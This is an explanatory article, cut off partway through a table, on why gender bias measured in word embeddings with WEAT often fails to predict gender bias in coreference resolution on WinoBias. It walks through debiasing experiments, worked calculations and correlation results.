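# Why gender bias measured in word embeddings often fails to predict gender bias in coreference resolution

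## Coreference resolution, word embeddings and two ways to measure gender bias

Researchers measure gender bias in language-processing systems in two main ways. An intrinsic measure uses the system's internals, without running it on a task: the lists of numbers that represent words, or the probabilities that a model assigns to words. An extrinsic measure compares how well the system performs a task, or what it produces, for different groups of people. Intrinsic measures take far less work, and many researchers have relied on them, assuming that a system with less biased word representations will make fewer biased errors. Experiments have often failed to support this assumption. The closest tests concern coreference resolution, the task of deciding whom a pronoun refers to.

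### The task

Coreference resolution means deciding which expressions in a text, including names and descriptions as well as pronouns, refer to the same person or thing. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call these expressions mentions in their textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*. The earlier mention that a pronoun refers to is its antecedent, and all the mentions of one person or thing form a cluster. In their example, a short passage about a banking executive, "Victoria Chen", "her", "the 38-year-old" and "she" form one cluster, while "Megabucks Banking" and "the company" belong to another. Coreference errors can cause translation errors. Spanish allows writers to omit the pronoun before a verb, and Jurafsky and Martin mention a Spanish news article about a female professor that a translation program rendered with "he says" because it had failed to identify who was speaking.

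English pronouns carry a useful clue in their gender. If a text mentions a mother and her son, "she" is the mother, and a good coreference system should use that. Most English words for occupations have no gender, though, so for them the clue is worth nothing. Take two sentences from WinoBias, a test set that Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, built for this purpose:

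- The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients.
- The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients.

In both sentences the pronoun refers to the physician, since a person with too many clients has a reason to hire help. In the US labour statistics that Zhao and colleagues used, women are 38% of physicians and 95% of secretaries. A system that has learned this pattern may link "he" to the physician, which is correct, and "she" to the secretary, which is wrong. The sentence with "he" is pro-stereotypical because its correct answer agrees with the gender that dominates the occupation, and the sentence with "she" is anti-stereotypical.

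### Words as vectors

A system can pick up such a pattern from its word embeddings. A word embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a word and is learned from the contexts in which the word occurs. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, worked with GloVe, a widely used collection of embeddings. It contains a 300-number vector for each of 2.2 million word forms, computed from 840 billion words of web text. Roughly, the more likely two words are to occur close together, the more similar their GloVe vectors are. If "nurse" occurs near "she" more often than near "he" on web pages, the vector for "nurse" will tend to be closer to the vector for "she" than to the vector for "he".

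Closeness here usually means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. One multiplies the vectors number by number, adds up the products and divides the sum by the lengths of both vectors. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6.

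GloVe vectors are static, meaning that a word has the same vector in every sentence. This was a problem for Caliskan and colleagues when they used first names such as "Will", because one vector has to cover both the name and the ordinary English word. They dropped the 20% of their names whose vectors were least similar to those of other names. Newer language models produce contextual embeddings, computing a new vector each time a word occurs from the words around it, so "physician" has a different vector in every sentence.

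### How a coreference system uses the vectors

*End-to-end Neural Coreference Resolution* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2017) introduced the system used in much of the work on static embeddings and coreference bias. The system's structure determines how much processing a bias in the embeddings must pass through before it can affect an answer.

The system starts with the words. Each word gets its 300 GloVe numbers, 50 more from an older embedding, and some further numbers that a small network computes from the word's spelling. The GloVe numbers and the 50 older ones are fixed, so training never changes them. A second network, a bidirectional LSTM, then runs through each sentence forwards and backwards. It produces a new vector for every word that depends on the rest of the sentence. (In this sense even a system with static embeddings works with context; the context enters one step later.)

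Next, the system treats every run of up to ten consecutive words, called a span, as a possible mention. These spans include "the physician", "the secretary" and "she", but also "hired the". The system represents each span by joining four things: the LSTM's vector for the first word, the LSTM's vector for the last word, a weighted average of the original word vectors inside the span, and a code for the span's length. The system learns the weights in that average, and Lee and colleagues found that they tend to be higher for the span's grammatical head, which in "the physician" is "physician".

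From these representations the system computes scores. Every span i gets a mention score m(i), which is high if the span looks like a reference to something. Every pair of a span i and an earlier span j gets an antecedent score a(i, j), which is high if j looks like the antecedent of i. The score for linking the two is their sum:

score(i, j) = m(i) + m(j) + a(i, j)

The option "no antecedent" always scores 0, so the system picks the earlier span with the highest score if that score is above 0, and otherwise makes no link. When it chooses between "the physician" and "the secretary" as the antecedent of "she", the mention score of "she" adds equally to both options, so the choice depends only on the two occupations' own mention scores and their antecedent scores. The system turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so a lead of only 0.5 makes "the secretary" about 1.65 times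 as probable as "the physician". A small effect of gender on the scores can reverse the answer when the sentence gives the system little else to use.

Lee and colleagues trained the model on OntoNotes, a collection of documents in which people have marked the correct clusters. The English part has 2,802 training documents, averaging 454 words each. Training adjusts the LSTM, the weights for averaging and the networks that compute the scores to give the correct antecedents as much probability as possible.

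The gender association in the embeddings can reach the antecedent score fairly directly. The network that computes this score receives both span representations and their element-wise product, part of which comes from the original word vectors. Lee and colleagues scaled these vectors to length 1, so for two single-word spans, summing the GloVe part of the product would give exactly the cosine similarity of the two words. Embedding bias tests use these similarities, so the scorer receives almost the same information as the tests.

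The scorer gives each product its own weight, learned from OntoNotes, rather than simply adding the products up, and combines them with the LSTM's output, the distance between the spans, the speaker and the genre. Training might make the numbers that separate "he" from "she" count heavily when the other span is an occupation, or hardly at all. Lee and colleagues measured how much the inputs contribute to general accuracy by leaving them out one at a time. The complete system scored 67.2 on the test documents in F1, which combines precision (the share of the system's links that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct links that it finds). On the development documents, leaving out GloVe lowered F1 by 2.4 points, while leaving out the features for distance and span length lowered it by 3.8. The embeddings therefore improve accuracy a good deal, but they are not the system's main source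 of it. These figures do not measure how much the embeddings contribute to gender errors in particular.

OntoNotes is also a source of gender associations. Zhao and colleagues found that over 80% of the entities in it that are referred to by a gendered pronoun are male, and that male mentions are more than twice as likely as female ones to contain a job title. A network can learn from such text that job titles go with "he" even if the embeddings contain no gender associations, as long as different occupations have different vectors.

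### The Word Embedding Association Test

The most common intrinsic measure for static embeddings is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). Caliskan and colleagues modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure associations in people. WEAT takes four lists of words. Two contain target words, X and Y, such as occupations people think of as male and occupations they think of as female. The other two contain attribute words, A and B, such as male terms ("man", "he", "brother") and female terms ("woman", "she", "sister").

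For each target word w, one first computes its association with the attributes:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

With male terms in A and female terms in B, a positive value means that the word lies closer to the male terms. The test then compares the two target lists:

difference = mean of s(x, A, B) over all x in X − mean of s(y, A, B) over all y in Y

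effect size = difference ÷ standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all words in X and Y together

Suppose, with invented numbers, that X holds two male-typed jobs and Y two female-typed ones:

| Word | List | Association s |
|---|---|---|
| carpenter | X | 0.15 |
| driver | X | 0.25 |
| nurse | Y | −0.25 |
| secretary | Y | −0.15 |

The mean for X is 0.20 and the mean for Y is −0.20, so the difference is 0.40. The four values average zero, their squares average 0.0425, and the square root of that, the population standard deviation, is about 0.206. Dividing 0.40 by 0.206 gives an effect size of about 1.94. (The sample version of the standard deviation, which divides by three instead of four, would give 1.68. With lists this short the choice matters.)

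With the population standard deviation, the largest possible effect size is 2, reached when all the words in X share one value and all the words in Y share another. The 1.94 above is therefore close to the maximum, even though no single association in the table is larger than 0.25. Effect size measures how cleanly the two lists separate, not how strong the associations are. If every association in the table shrank by half, the difference would fall to 0.20, but the standard deviation would also halve, and the effect size would still be 1.94. An experiment that uses WEAT effect size to track debiasing, which means changing embeddings to lower their measured bias, can therefore miss such a reduction.

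Caliskan and colleagues also gave WEAT a significance test. Its statistic uses sums instead of means and equals 0.80 in the example. The test divides the target words into two equal lists in every possible way and counts how often another division gives a higher value. Four target words allow only six divisions, so even the most extreme one would come up by chance one time in six. Two lists of eight words allow 12,870 divisions. With eight male names, eight female names and eight words each for career and family, the GloVe vectors gave an effect size of 1.81, with male names more strongly associated with career than female names were.

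*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises caution with WEAT results and cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias. Scores also depend on which words are in the lists.

WEAT needs one vector per word, so it does not apply directly to contextual embeddings. *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) describes a workaround by Kurita and colleagues, who put the target and attribute words into template sentences and measure bias there. Guo and Caliskan proposed another adaptation in 2021, the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT).

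### WinoBias

WinoBias is modelled on the Winograd schema, a kind of puzzle about pronouns. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023) gives a well-known example, in which a trophy does not fit into a suitcase because "it" is too big, or too small. Changing the adjective changes what "it" refers to, and the reader has to know how objects fit into one another to work out which is meant. Zhao and colleagues replaced the objects with people identified only by occupation.

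The dataset uses 40 occupations from the US Department of Labor's 2017 figures. Women are a minority in 20 of them, from carpenter (2% women) to salesperson (48%), and the majority in the other 20, from editor (52%) to secretary (95%). The dividing line is 50%, so "salesperson" counts as a male occupation and "editor" as a female one, although their shares of women differ by only four percentage points. The dataset contains 3,160 sentences, half for development and half for testing. Each sentence names two occupations and contains a pronoun that refers to one of them, and each comes in a version with a male pronoun and a version with a female one. Every occupation is the correct answer equally often with male and female pronouns.

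The sentences follow two templates. In Type 1, only meaning decides the answer. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) cites a sentence that begins "The farmer knows the editor because he/she" and has two possible endings. Women are 22% of farmers and 52% of editors, which gives four cases:

| Ending | Correct answer | With "he" | With "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| likes the book | the farmer | pro-stereotypical | anti-stereotypical |
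| is really famous | the editor | anti-stereotypical | pro-stereotypical |

Grammar helps identify the referent in Type 2 sentences, such as "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient." If the secretary were both the person telling and the person told, English would require "himself" or "herself", so "him" must be the physician. Zhao and colleagues expected systems to do better on Type 2 for this reason. A bias that appears only in Type 1 might mean that a system falls back on gender when it lacks the knowledge to work out the answer, whereas a bias in Type 2 means that gender influences the system's answer even though the grammar supplies the correct one.

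Hugging Face's *WinoBias* page, from which many researchers download the sentences, accordingly offers four subsets: each type in a pro-stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical version. To compute the WinoBias gap, one runs the coreference system on both versions and subtracts:

gap = performance on pro-stereotypical sentences − performance on anti-stereotypical sentences

If a system scores 80 on the pro-stereotypical sentences and 60 on the anti-stereotypical ones, its gap is 20 points. Studies use different performance measures. Zhao and colleagues used F1 and reported the absolute difference, which averaged 21.1 points across the three systems they tested. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, used precision and recall separately. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic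 Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, used F1, precision and recall, and kept the sign of the difference. The sign is useful when researchers alter embeddings, because a system can become better at the anti-stereotypical sentences than at the pro-stereotypical ones.

The gap is a good measure because the two versions of a sentence differ only in the pronoun. A system that is weak at coreference in general will do badly on both versions, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared weakness. Any remaining difference has to come from how the system combines the pronoun's gender with the occupations.

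Zhao and colleagues consider a system to pass the test if, for each sentence type, it is equally accurate on pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. They caution in a footnote that the test can show that a system has gender bias, but a system that passes may still be biased. For example, a system might resolve "she" less accurately than "he" by the same amount for every occupation. Half the sentences in each version contain a female pronoun, so the loss in accuracy would be the same in both and the gap would be zero, even though the system works worse for women. A system that ignored the pronoun and picked one of the two occupations at random would also have a gap of about zero, but it would be wrong about half the time.

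*Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) gives a more recent example, from current language models. It added the kinds of grammatical errors that language learners make to WinoBias-style sentences. One sentence was "The cleaner eats more than the laborer because he works harder", where "he" refers to the cleaner, and 89% of cleaners are women. A Qwen model correctly linked "he" to the cleaner in the original sentence, but chose the laborer in most of its attempts when the sentence contained learner errors. With "she" in place of "he", the model answered correctly despite the errors. A model can therefore answer a clean test sentence correctly and still show a stereotype when the input is harder. The study picked these sentences as illustrations, so they do not show how common the effect is.

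The sentences have other limitations, including some faulty labels and a small number of occupations and templates. Zhao and colleagues do not regard their templates as complete. The developers of AllenNLP, a software library that includes a reader for the data, call WinoBias "effectively a toy dataset" with little use beyond checking a model for bias. Its narrowness is useful here because it tests only the association between gender and occupation, which WEAT can test in the embeddings with nearly the same words. An intrinsic measure should therefore be more likely to predict an extrinsic one in this case than in others.

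### Why researchers preferred to measure the embeddings

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on bias in language processing that had appeared by May 2020. Embeddings were the most common topic, with 54 papers, and coreference resolution came next among the individual tasks, with 20. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues then counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or a version of it for whole sentences.

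The work each measure requires explains much of this. With eight words in each of the four lists, WEAT takes 256 cosine similarities, which a laptop can compute immediately from vectors that anyone can download. It needs no labelled text and no system trained for a particular task. Measuring the WinoBias gap for the same embedding requires training a coreference system on top of it, which in the set-up of Lee and colleagues means up to 150 passes through the OntoNotes training documents. A second embedding needs a second training run, because the system's upper layers have adapted to the vectors they were trained with. Word lists are also easier to adapt to other languages than a test set and a corpus with marked coreference clusters, and by 2020 researchers had translated WEAT into six other languages.

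There was also a more principled reason to measure bias in embeddings, which is that one embedding can be used in many different systems, such as translation, search and sorting job applications. If bias in the embedding causes bias in all of them, it makes sense to measure and remove it once, in the embedding. Many papers argued this way. Blodgett and colleagues found that papers on embeddings were especially likely to justify themselves by harmful effects in later applications without measuring those effects. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues wrote that research on debiasing embeddings depends on the hypothesis that debiasing them will reduce bias in applications, and that they knew of no earlier work that had confirmed this.

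The hypothesis was plausible. Caliskan and colleagues computed how strongly the word vectors for 50 occupations leaned towards female terms, and compared this with the percentage of women in each occupation according to US labour statistics for 2015. The correlation was 0.90. Zhao and colleagues used a later edition of the same kind of statistics to decide which WinoBias sentences count as stereotypical. An embedding that reproduces the labour statistics so well therefore contains the information that would lead a coreference system to make stereotypical errors on WinoBias, if the system used it. The design of Lee and colleagues' system does not settle whether it does.

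### What "predicting" task bias can mean

A proxy is a measure that people use in place of one that is harder to take. Researchers who ask whether WEAT, or any intrinsic measure, predicts the WinoBias gap may have different uses in mind, and a proxy can be good for one use and useless for another.

A developer choosing among several embeddings needs the proxy only to rank them correctly. The embedding with the lowest WEAT score should lead to the coreference system with the smallest gap, the next lowest to the next smallest, and so on.

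Somebody trying to reduce bias also needs the proxy and the task bias each to fall whenever the other does. Correct ranking does not guarantee this. Two embeddings may differ in both their WEAT scores and the resulting gaps because they were trained on different collections of text, which influence both. An intervention aimed only at the WEAT score can then lower it without changing the gap. The opposite failure is easy to produce in Lee and colleagues' system by keeping the embeddings fixed and training the upper layers on OntoNotes together with a copy in which male and female terms are swapped. The gap may shrink, as it did when Zhao and colleagues trained on such copies, but the WEAT score will stay the same because the vectors have not changed.

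The most demanding use of a proxy is to certify that a system is unbiased based on its embeddings. This requires a proxy that is zero only when the task bias is zero. Suppose that three versions of a system have WEAT scores of 0, 0.5 and 1.0 and WinoBias gaps of 10, 15 and 20 points, respectively. The WEAT scores rank the versions perfectly by WinoBias gap, but the version with a WEAT score of zero still has a gap of 10 points.

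Most of the experimental results are correlations, reported as Pearson's r, Spearman's rho or R squared. Pearson's r measures how closely pairs of values follow a straight line, and runs from −1 for a perfect falling line to 1 for a perfect rising one. Spearman's rho is the same calculation on ranks, so it measures how consistently one quantity rises with the other, even if the relation isn't a straight line. R squared is the share of the variation in one quantity that a line fitted to the other accounts for. With a single predictor, it equals the square of Pearson's r, so the Pearson's r of 0.90 between embeddings and labour statistics corresponds to an R squared of 0.81. When Caliskan and colleagues compared the gender associations of occupations in GloVe with those in another embedding, word2vec, they got a Pearson's r of 0.88 and a Spearman's rho of 0.86, which suggests that the relation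 is close to a straight line and doesn't depend on a few extreme words.

Spearman's rho fits the ranking question best. For the question about change, it matters a lot whether the pairs of values come from different models as released, or from many versions of one model with its bias deliberately lowered or raised. Katô and Miyao object to an earlier comparison of 19 pretrained language models because none of the 19 had undergone debiasing, and they hold that a correlation study needs many data points at many levels of bias. Their objection matters most if the aim is to find out whether debiasing works, and rather less if the aim is to choose among the 19. The question about zero can't be answered with a correlation coefficient. In the example with gaps of 10, 15 and 20 points, Pearson's r, Spearman's rho and R squared are all exactly 1, and finding the 10 points that remain requires looking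 at the gap itself in the systems whose WEAT score is close to zero.

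## Replacing the embeddings in the first WinoBias experiments

Zhao and colleagues published WinoBias together with an experiment on where coreference bias comes from. They suspected both the training text and the ready-made resources built into a system, such as word embeddings. They altered these separately and together, retrained the systems and measured the bias again.

### Three systems, one of them with embeddings

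Of the three systems they tested, only the neural one, by Lee and colleagues, uses word embeddings. Stanford's system applies hand-written rules, and Berkeley's is a statistical model that learns how to weigh features chosen by its designers. On the development half of WinoBias, the gaps in F1 points were:

| System | Type 1 gap | Type 2 gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based (Stanford) | 39.2 | 21.3 |
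| Neural (Lee and colleagues) | 26.6 | 13.5 |
| Feature-rich (Berkeley) | 10.6 | 15.7 |

These six figures average 21.1 points. The most biased system is rule-based, uses no embeddings and is not trained on OntoNotes. Like other older systems, it gets gender information from lists mined from large amounts of text, which record how often a noun phrase occurs as male, female, neutral or plural. Because the rules could not be retrained, Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of such lists in the Berkeley system. When they made the male and female counts equal for every phrase, its Type 1 gap fell from 9.1 points to 0.2 and its Type 2 gap from 13.5 to 3.6. The starting figures are slightly lower here because they had already replaced the names in its training text. A coreference system can therefore pick up occupational stereotypes from a table of counts, where a test of embeddings would not find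 them.

Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), working at the same time on a similar set of sentences, also found gender bias in three publicly available systems. The bias for each occupation correlated with employment statistics.

### Hard debiasing

For the neural system, the resource to change was the word embedding. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) had introduced a method for this called hard debiasing, developed on word2vec vectors trained on Google News.

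The first step is to find a gender direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words, including "she" and "he", "mother" and "father", and "Mary" and "John", and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. The ten differences are not parallel, partly because some words have other uses, as in "to man the station". Principal component analysis finds the direction that accounts for the most of their variation, and here that direction accounted for most of it. The vector g has length 1 and points in this direction.

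The second step, neutralising, removes g from every word that should have no gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to list 218 words that are gendered by definition, out of a vocabulary of 26,377, and treated all the others as neutral. For a neutral word w, one computes how far its vector extends along g, subtracts that part, and rescales the remainder to length 1:

new w = (w − (w · g) g) ÷ length of (w − (w · g) g)

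In an invented embedding with three numbers per word, the gender direction g is (1, 0, 0), "she" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), "he" is (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and "nurse" is (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). The cosine similarity of "nurse" is 0.872 with "she" and 0.152 with "he". Removing the gender part of "nurse" leaves (0, 0.64, 0.48), and rescaling that to length 1 gives (0, 0.8, 0.6). The new vector's cosine similarity with each pronoun is 0.64.

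The two pronouns in this example differ only along g. Real pairs also differ in other ways, so neutralising "nurse" would not make it equally similar to both words. A third step, equalising, corrects this by replacing the parts of the two vectors outside g with their average, then placing the two words at equal distances on opposite sides of the centre along g. Bolukbasi and colleagues proved that every neutralised word is then equally similar to both members of every equalised pair. If the attribute lists in WEAT consist of such pairs, every neutralised occupation has an association of exactly zero.

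Bolukbasi and colleagues used the original embedding to generate 150 analogies to "she" and "he", and a majority of crowd workers judged 19% of them stereotypical. Hard debiasing reduced this to 6%. Scores on three standard benchmarks of word similarity and analogy barely changed; the largest change was from 54.5 to 54.1. Bolukbasi and colleagues concluded that applications could use the new embeddings without amplifying gender bias, but they had tested only analogies and word similarities, so checking this required an experiment like that of Zhao and colleagues.

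### Swapping gender in the training text

The second suspected source of bias was the training text, OntoNotes, which mentions more men than women and more men with job titles than women with job titles. Zhao and colleagues found this imbalance in every genre. To counter it, they made a copy of the text with the genders swapped and trained the system on both versions.

Zhao and colleagues first replaced names with codes, so that a program changing "his" to "her" in "John went to his house" would produce "E1 went to her house" instead of giving John a female pronoun. Crowd workers then rewrote gendered phrases from the OntoNotes development documents for the opposite gender, and the researchers derived replacement rules from the edits, such as "she" to "he" and "mother" to "father". "Her" can become either "him" or "his", so the program chose between them by part of speech.

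Lu, Wu and colleagues independently developed nearly the same method in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) and called it counterfactual data augmentation. The correct coreference clusters stay the same in the gender-swapped copy, so an occupation linked to "he" in the original is linked to "she" in the copy, and gender no longer helps predict which pronoun refers to which occupation. Lu and colleagues kept names unchanged, along with any gendered word that referred to a named person, so "Queen Elizabeth" did not become "King Elizabeth".

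A review by Sun, Gaut and colleagues (2019), *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, lists three drawbacks of gender swapping: it doubles the training text, needs word lists that can be expensive to make, and sometimes produces nonsense such as "he gave birth". Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, in *It's All in the Name*, later used a name-based version to reduce bias in word embeddings themselves. In the experiments here, swapping changes only the coreference training text, not the word vectors.

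### The neural system's results

Zhao and colleagues trained the neural system in five configurations and reported absolute differences. The table gives F1 on the WinoBias development sentences and, in the last column, on ordinary OntoNotes documents. It adds a minus sign to the difference where the system did better on the anti-stereotypical sentences.

| Configuration | Type 1 pro / anti | Type 1 gap | Type 2 pro / anti | Type 2 gap | OntoNotes |
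|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.0 / 49.4 | 26.6 | 88.7 / 75.2 | 13.5 | 67.7 |
| Names anonymised | 73.5 / 51.2 | 21.3 | 86.3 / 70.3 | 16.1 | 66.4 |
| Anonymised, debiased embeddings | 67.2 / 59.3 | 7.9 | 81.4 / 82.3 | −0.9 | 66.5 |
| Anonymised, gender-swapped copy | 65.1 / 59.2 | 5.9 | 86.5 / 83.7 | 2.8 | 66.2 |
| All three changes | 63.9 / 62.8 | 1.1 | 81.3 / 83.4 | −2.1 | 66.3 |

(The published gap of 21.3 does not match the two scores beside it, which differ by 22.3. One of the three numbers is probably a misprint, and the discrepancy is too small to affect the argument.)

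With anonymised names in both cases, changing the embeddings reduced the Type 1 gap from 21.3 points to 7.9 and removed the Type 2 gap. But adding the gender-swapped copy of the training data while keeping the ordinary embeddings reduced the Type 1 gap by about as much. With all three changes, the Type 1 gap was 1.1 points, and neither that gap nor the remaining Type 2 gap was statistically significant.

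The average Type 1 score stayed between 62.2 and 63.4 because the debiased systems gained about as much on anti-stereotypical sentences as they lost on pro-stereotypical ones. They had not become better at working out whom a pronoun referred to. About 12 points of the original score of 76.0 on pro-stereotypical sentences came from gender cues that happened to point to the right person.

The ranking of the two remedies is less certain than the size of their effects. Zhao and colleagues report one figure per configuration, without a range over repeated training runs, and the gap also depends on which sentences are tested. The unmodified Berkeley system had a Type 1 gap of 10.6 points on the development half and 4.6 on the test half. A two-point difference between debiased embeddings and swapped text is therefore weak evidence that one works better than the other. The main result held on the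 test half, where all three changes together reduced the neural system's gap from 27.2 to 2.1 points on Type 1 and from 11.3 to 0.4 on Type 2.

*Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, a follow-up by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), reprints the gaps of 26.6 and 1.1 but labels the second system only as having data augmentation. That system also used debiased embeddings, so it is easy to credit the smaller gap to augmentation alone. The gap was 5.9 with gender-swapped text and ordinary embeddings.

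### How the two sources combine

Four of the five configurations use anonymised names and cover every combination of ordinary or debiased embeddings with original or augmented text. Lu and colleagues trained Lee and colleagues' system with the same four combinations, but didn't anonymise names and measured bias differently. In simple sentences such as "The doctor ran because he is late", they recorded how much the score for linking the pronoun to the occupation changed when "she" replaced "he". They averaged this change over the sentences for each occupation, then averaged the absolute values over all occupations.

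| Embeddings | Training text | Type 1 gap (Zhao and colleagues) | Score difference (Lu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Original | 21.3 | 3.00 |
| Debiased | Original | 7.9 | 2.03 |
| Ordinary | With swapped copy | 5.9 | 1.03 |
| Debiased | With swapped copy | 1.1 | 0.51 |

In both experiments, debiased embeddings helped less once the training text was balanced. They lowered the WinoBias gap by 13.4 points with the original text and by 4.8 with the augmented text, and they lowered Lu and colleagues' measure by 0.97 and 0.52 respectively. This may be because the system's antecedent scorer learns how much weight to give each part of the word vectors. In the original OntoNotes, a job title together with "he" is a good sign of a link, so the scorer does better in training by using whatever gender information the vectors contain. Adding the gender-swapped copy removes that advantage.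 Lu and colleagues also found that gender bias grew during training on the original text, as the models got better at fitting it, and that augmentation counteracted this growth.

Debiased embeddings alone reduced the WinoBias gap by 63%, but they reduced the score difference in Lu and colleagues' experiments by 32%. The different measures may explain part of this disagreement. Lu and colleagues' sentences contain only one occupation, so a change in the score does not necessarily produce a wrong answer, whereas on WinoBias a small change can switch the answer from one occupation to the other.

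Other experiments with the same neural system and hard-debiased GloVe vectors also gave weaker results on WinoBias itself. *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (2018) reported a gap of 15.7 points, and *Double-Hard Debias* (2020) reported gaps of 19.7 points on Type 1 and 2.3 on Type 2. The 7.9-point gap in the original experiment therefore seems to be at the favourable end of a wide range.

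One possible reason is anonymisation, since Zhao and colleagues did not try debiased embeddings without it. Another is the change of vectors. They write that they replaced GloVe with debiased vectors from Bolukbasi and colleagues, whose own debiased embedding was word2vec trained on news. If Zhao and colleagues used that embedding, they changed the embedding method and training text as well as the gender bias. They mention replacing only GloVe, but the system also takes 50 numbers per word from an older embedding, which may have kept its gender associations.

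OntoNotes would remain a source of bias even if the word vectors were perfectly neutralised. Hard debiasing does not fully neutralise them. Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that stereotypically female words still cluster together afterwards.

### Reversing gender in ordinary text

WinoBias sentences are built to be difficult, so Zhao and colleagues also looked for bias in ordinary documents. The OntoNotes development documents had too few female entities to test separately, so the team swapped the gender of everyone in the anonymised documents and ran the systems on both versions. The neural system scored 66.4 on the original text and 65.9 on the reversed text, and the Berkeley system scored 61.3 and 60.3. Mistakes made by the swapping program may account for some of these small losses.

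The 66.4 is also the OntoNotes score of the neural system trained on anonymised names, which has a gap of about 21 points on Type 1. So a system can be strongly biased on WinoBias and lose only half a point when the genders in its test documents are swapped. Swapping a whole document keeps its other clues intact. A mother with the pronoun "she" becomes a father with the pronoun "he", and grammar, distance and repeated words still point to the right antecedent. Zhao and colleagues conclude that systems often ignore gender when they have enough other evidence. F1 over whole documents is also an insensitive measure of this bias, since it counts every link, including those between company names, and occupations competing for a pronoun make up only a small part of it.

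### A causal effect without a correlation

These experiments give good evidence that biased embeddings contribute to biased coreference. In several experiments, researchers changed the embeddings, retrained the system and saw the gap fall, although by very different amounts. This is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation across existing systems would be, because those systems differ in many other ways.

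Replacing the embeddings gives much less evidence about whether an intrinsic measure can predict the gap. Zhao and colleagues did not compute WEAT or any other bias score for their embeddings. Even if they had, they would have had only two points, one for the ordinary embedding and one for the debiased embedding, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly.

WEAT would have failed as a proxy in one of their comparisons. The GloVe vectors, and so the WEAT score, were the same, but the Type 1 gap was 21.3 points without the swapped copy and 5.9 with it.

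## The 2021 test of whether WEAT predicts bias in coreference

Testing whether WEAT predicts the WinoBias gap requires many embeddings with different amounts of bias, and a coreference system trained on each. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues ran the first such test in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, the final version of which was published in August 2021. Despite the title, they found a correlation in coreference for one of the two kinds of embedding they tried.

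Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had some reason to expect a weak relation between WEAT and bias in coreference. WEAT was first used to show that associations known from the Implicit Association Test also occur in word vectors. Other researchers later used it to predict bias, by what Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues call "a somewhat muddy logical journey". In 2016 Faruqui and colleagues had also shown that scores on word similarity and analogies, which researchers use to judge the general quality of an embedding, do not correlate well with performance in applications.

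### Making embeddings with more and less bias

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues started with an embedding trained on ordinary text. They computed its WEAT effect size, trained a task system on it and measured the system's performance gap. Then they altered the embedding to lower or raise its bias and took both measurements again. Each altered embedding added one pair of values, and they compared the pairs using Pearson's r and scatterplots. Earlier studies had only tried to reduce bias. Raising it as well (overbiasing) adds data points and spreads them over a wider range, which makes a real relation easier to see.

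They did this for coreference and, as a comparison, for hate speech detection, where a system decides whether a tweet is hateful.

| Task | Kind of bias | WEAT tests | Correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| English coreference | Gender | 6, 7 and 8 | 12 |
| English hate speech | Gender | 6, 7 and 8 | 12 |
| Spanish hate speech | Gender | One new test | 4 |
| Spanish hate speech | Against migrants | One new test | 4 |

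The last column multiplies the number of WEAT tests by two embedding methods and two performance measures. The 32 correlations overlap a good deal because WEAT 6, 7 and 8 are three scores for the same embedding, and all three are paired with the same gap from the same trained system.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used two embedding methods, word2vec and fastText. Their version of word2vec learns vectors by training a small network to predict which words occur near a given word. fastText works similarly, but builds a word's vector partly from vectors for the character sequences inside it. For coreference, they trained both on about 440 million words of Wikipedia. They then put the vectors into Lee and colleagues' system and trained that system on OntoNotes with the published settings. The vectors stayed frozen during training, so an embedding's WEAT score still applied to the vectors in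 the finished system.

### WEAT 6, 7 and 8

Caliskan and colleagues had defined ten WEAT tests, each with fixed word lists. Three of them concern gender:

| Test | First target list | Second target list |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT 6 | Career: business, career, corporation, executive, management, office, professional, salary | Family: children, cousins, family, home, marriage, parents, relatives, wedding |
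| WEAT 7 | Maths: addition, algebra, calculus, computation, equations, geometry, math, numbers | Arts: art, dance, drama, literature, novel, poetry, sculpture, symphony |
| WEAT 8 | Science: astronomy, chemistry, Einstein, experiment, NASA, physics, science, technology | Arts: art, dance, drama, literature, novel, poetry, Shakespeare, symphony |

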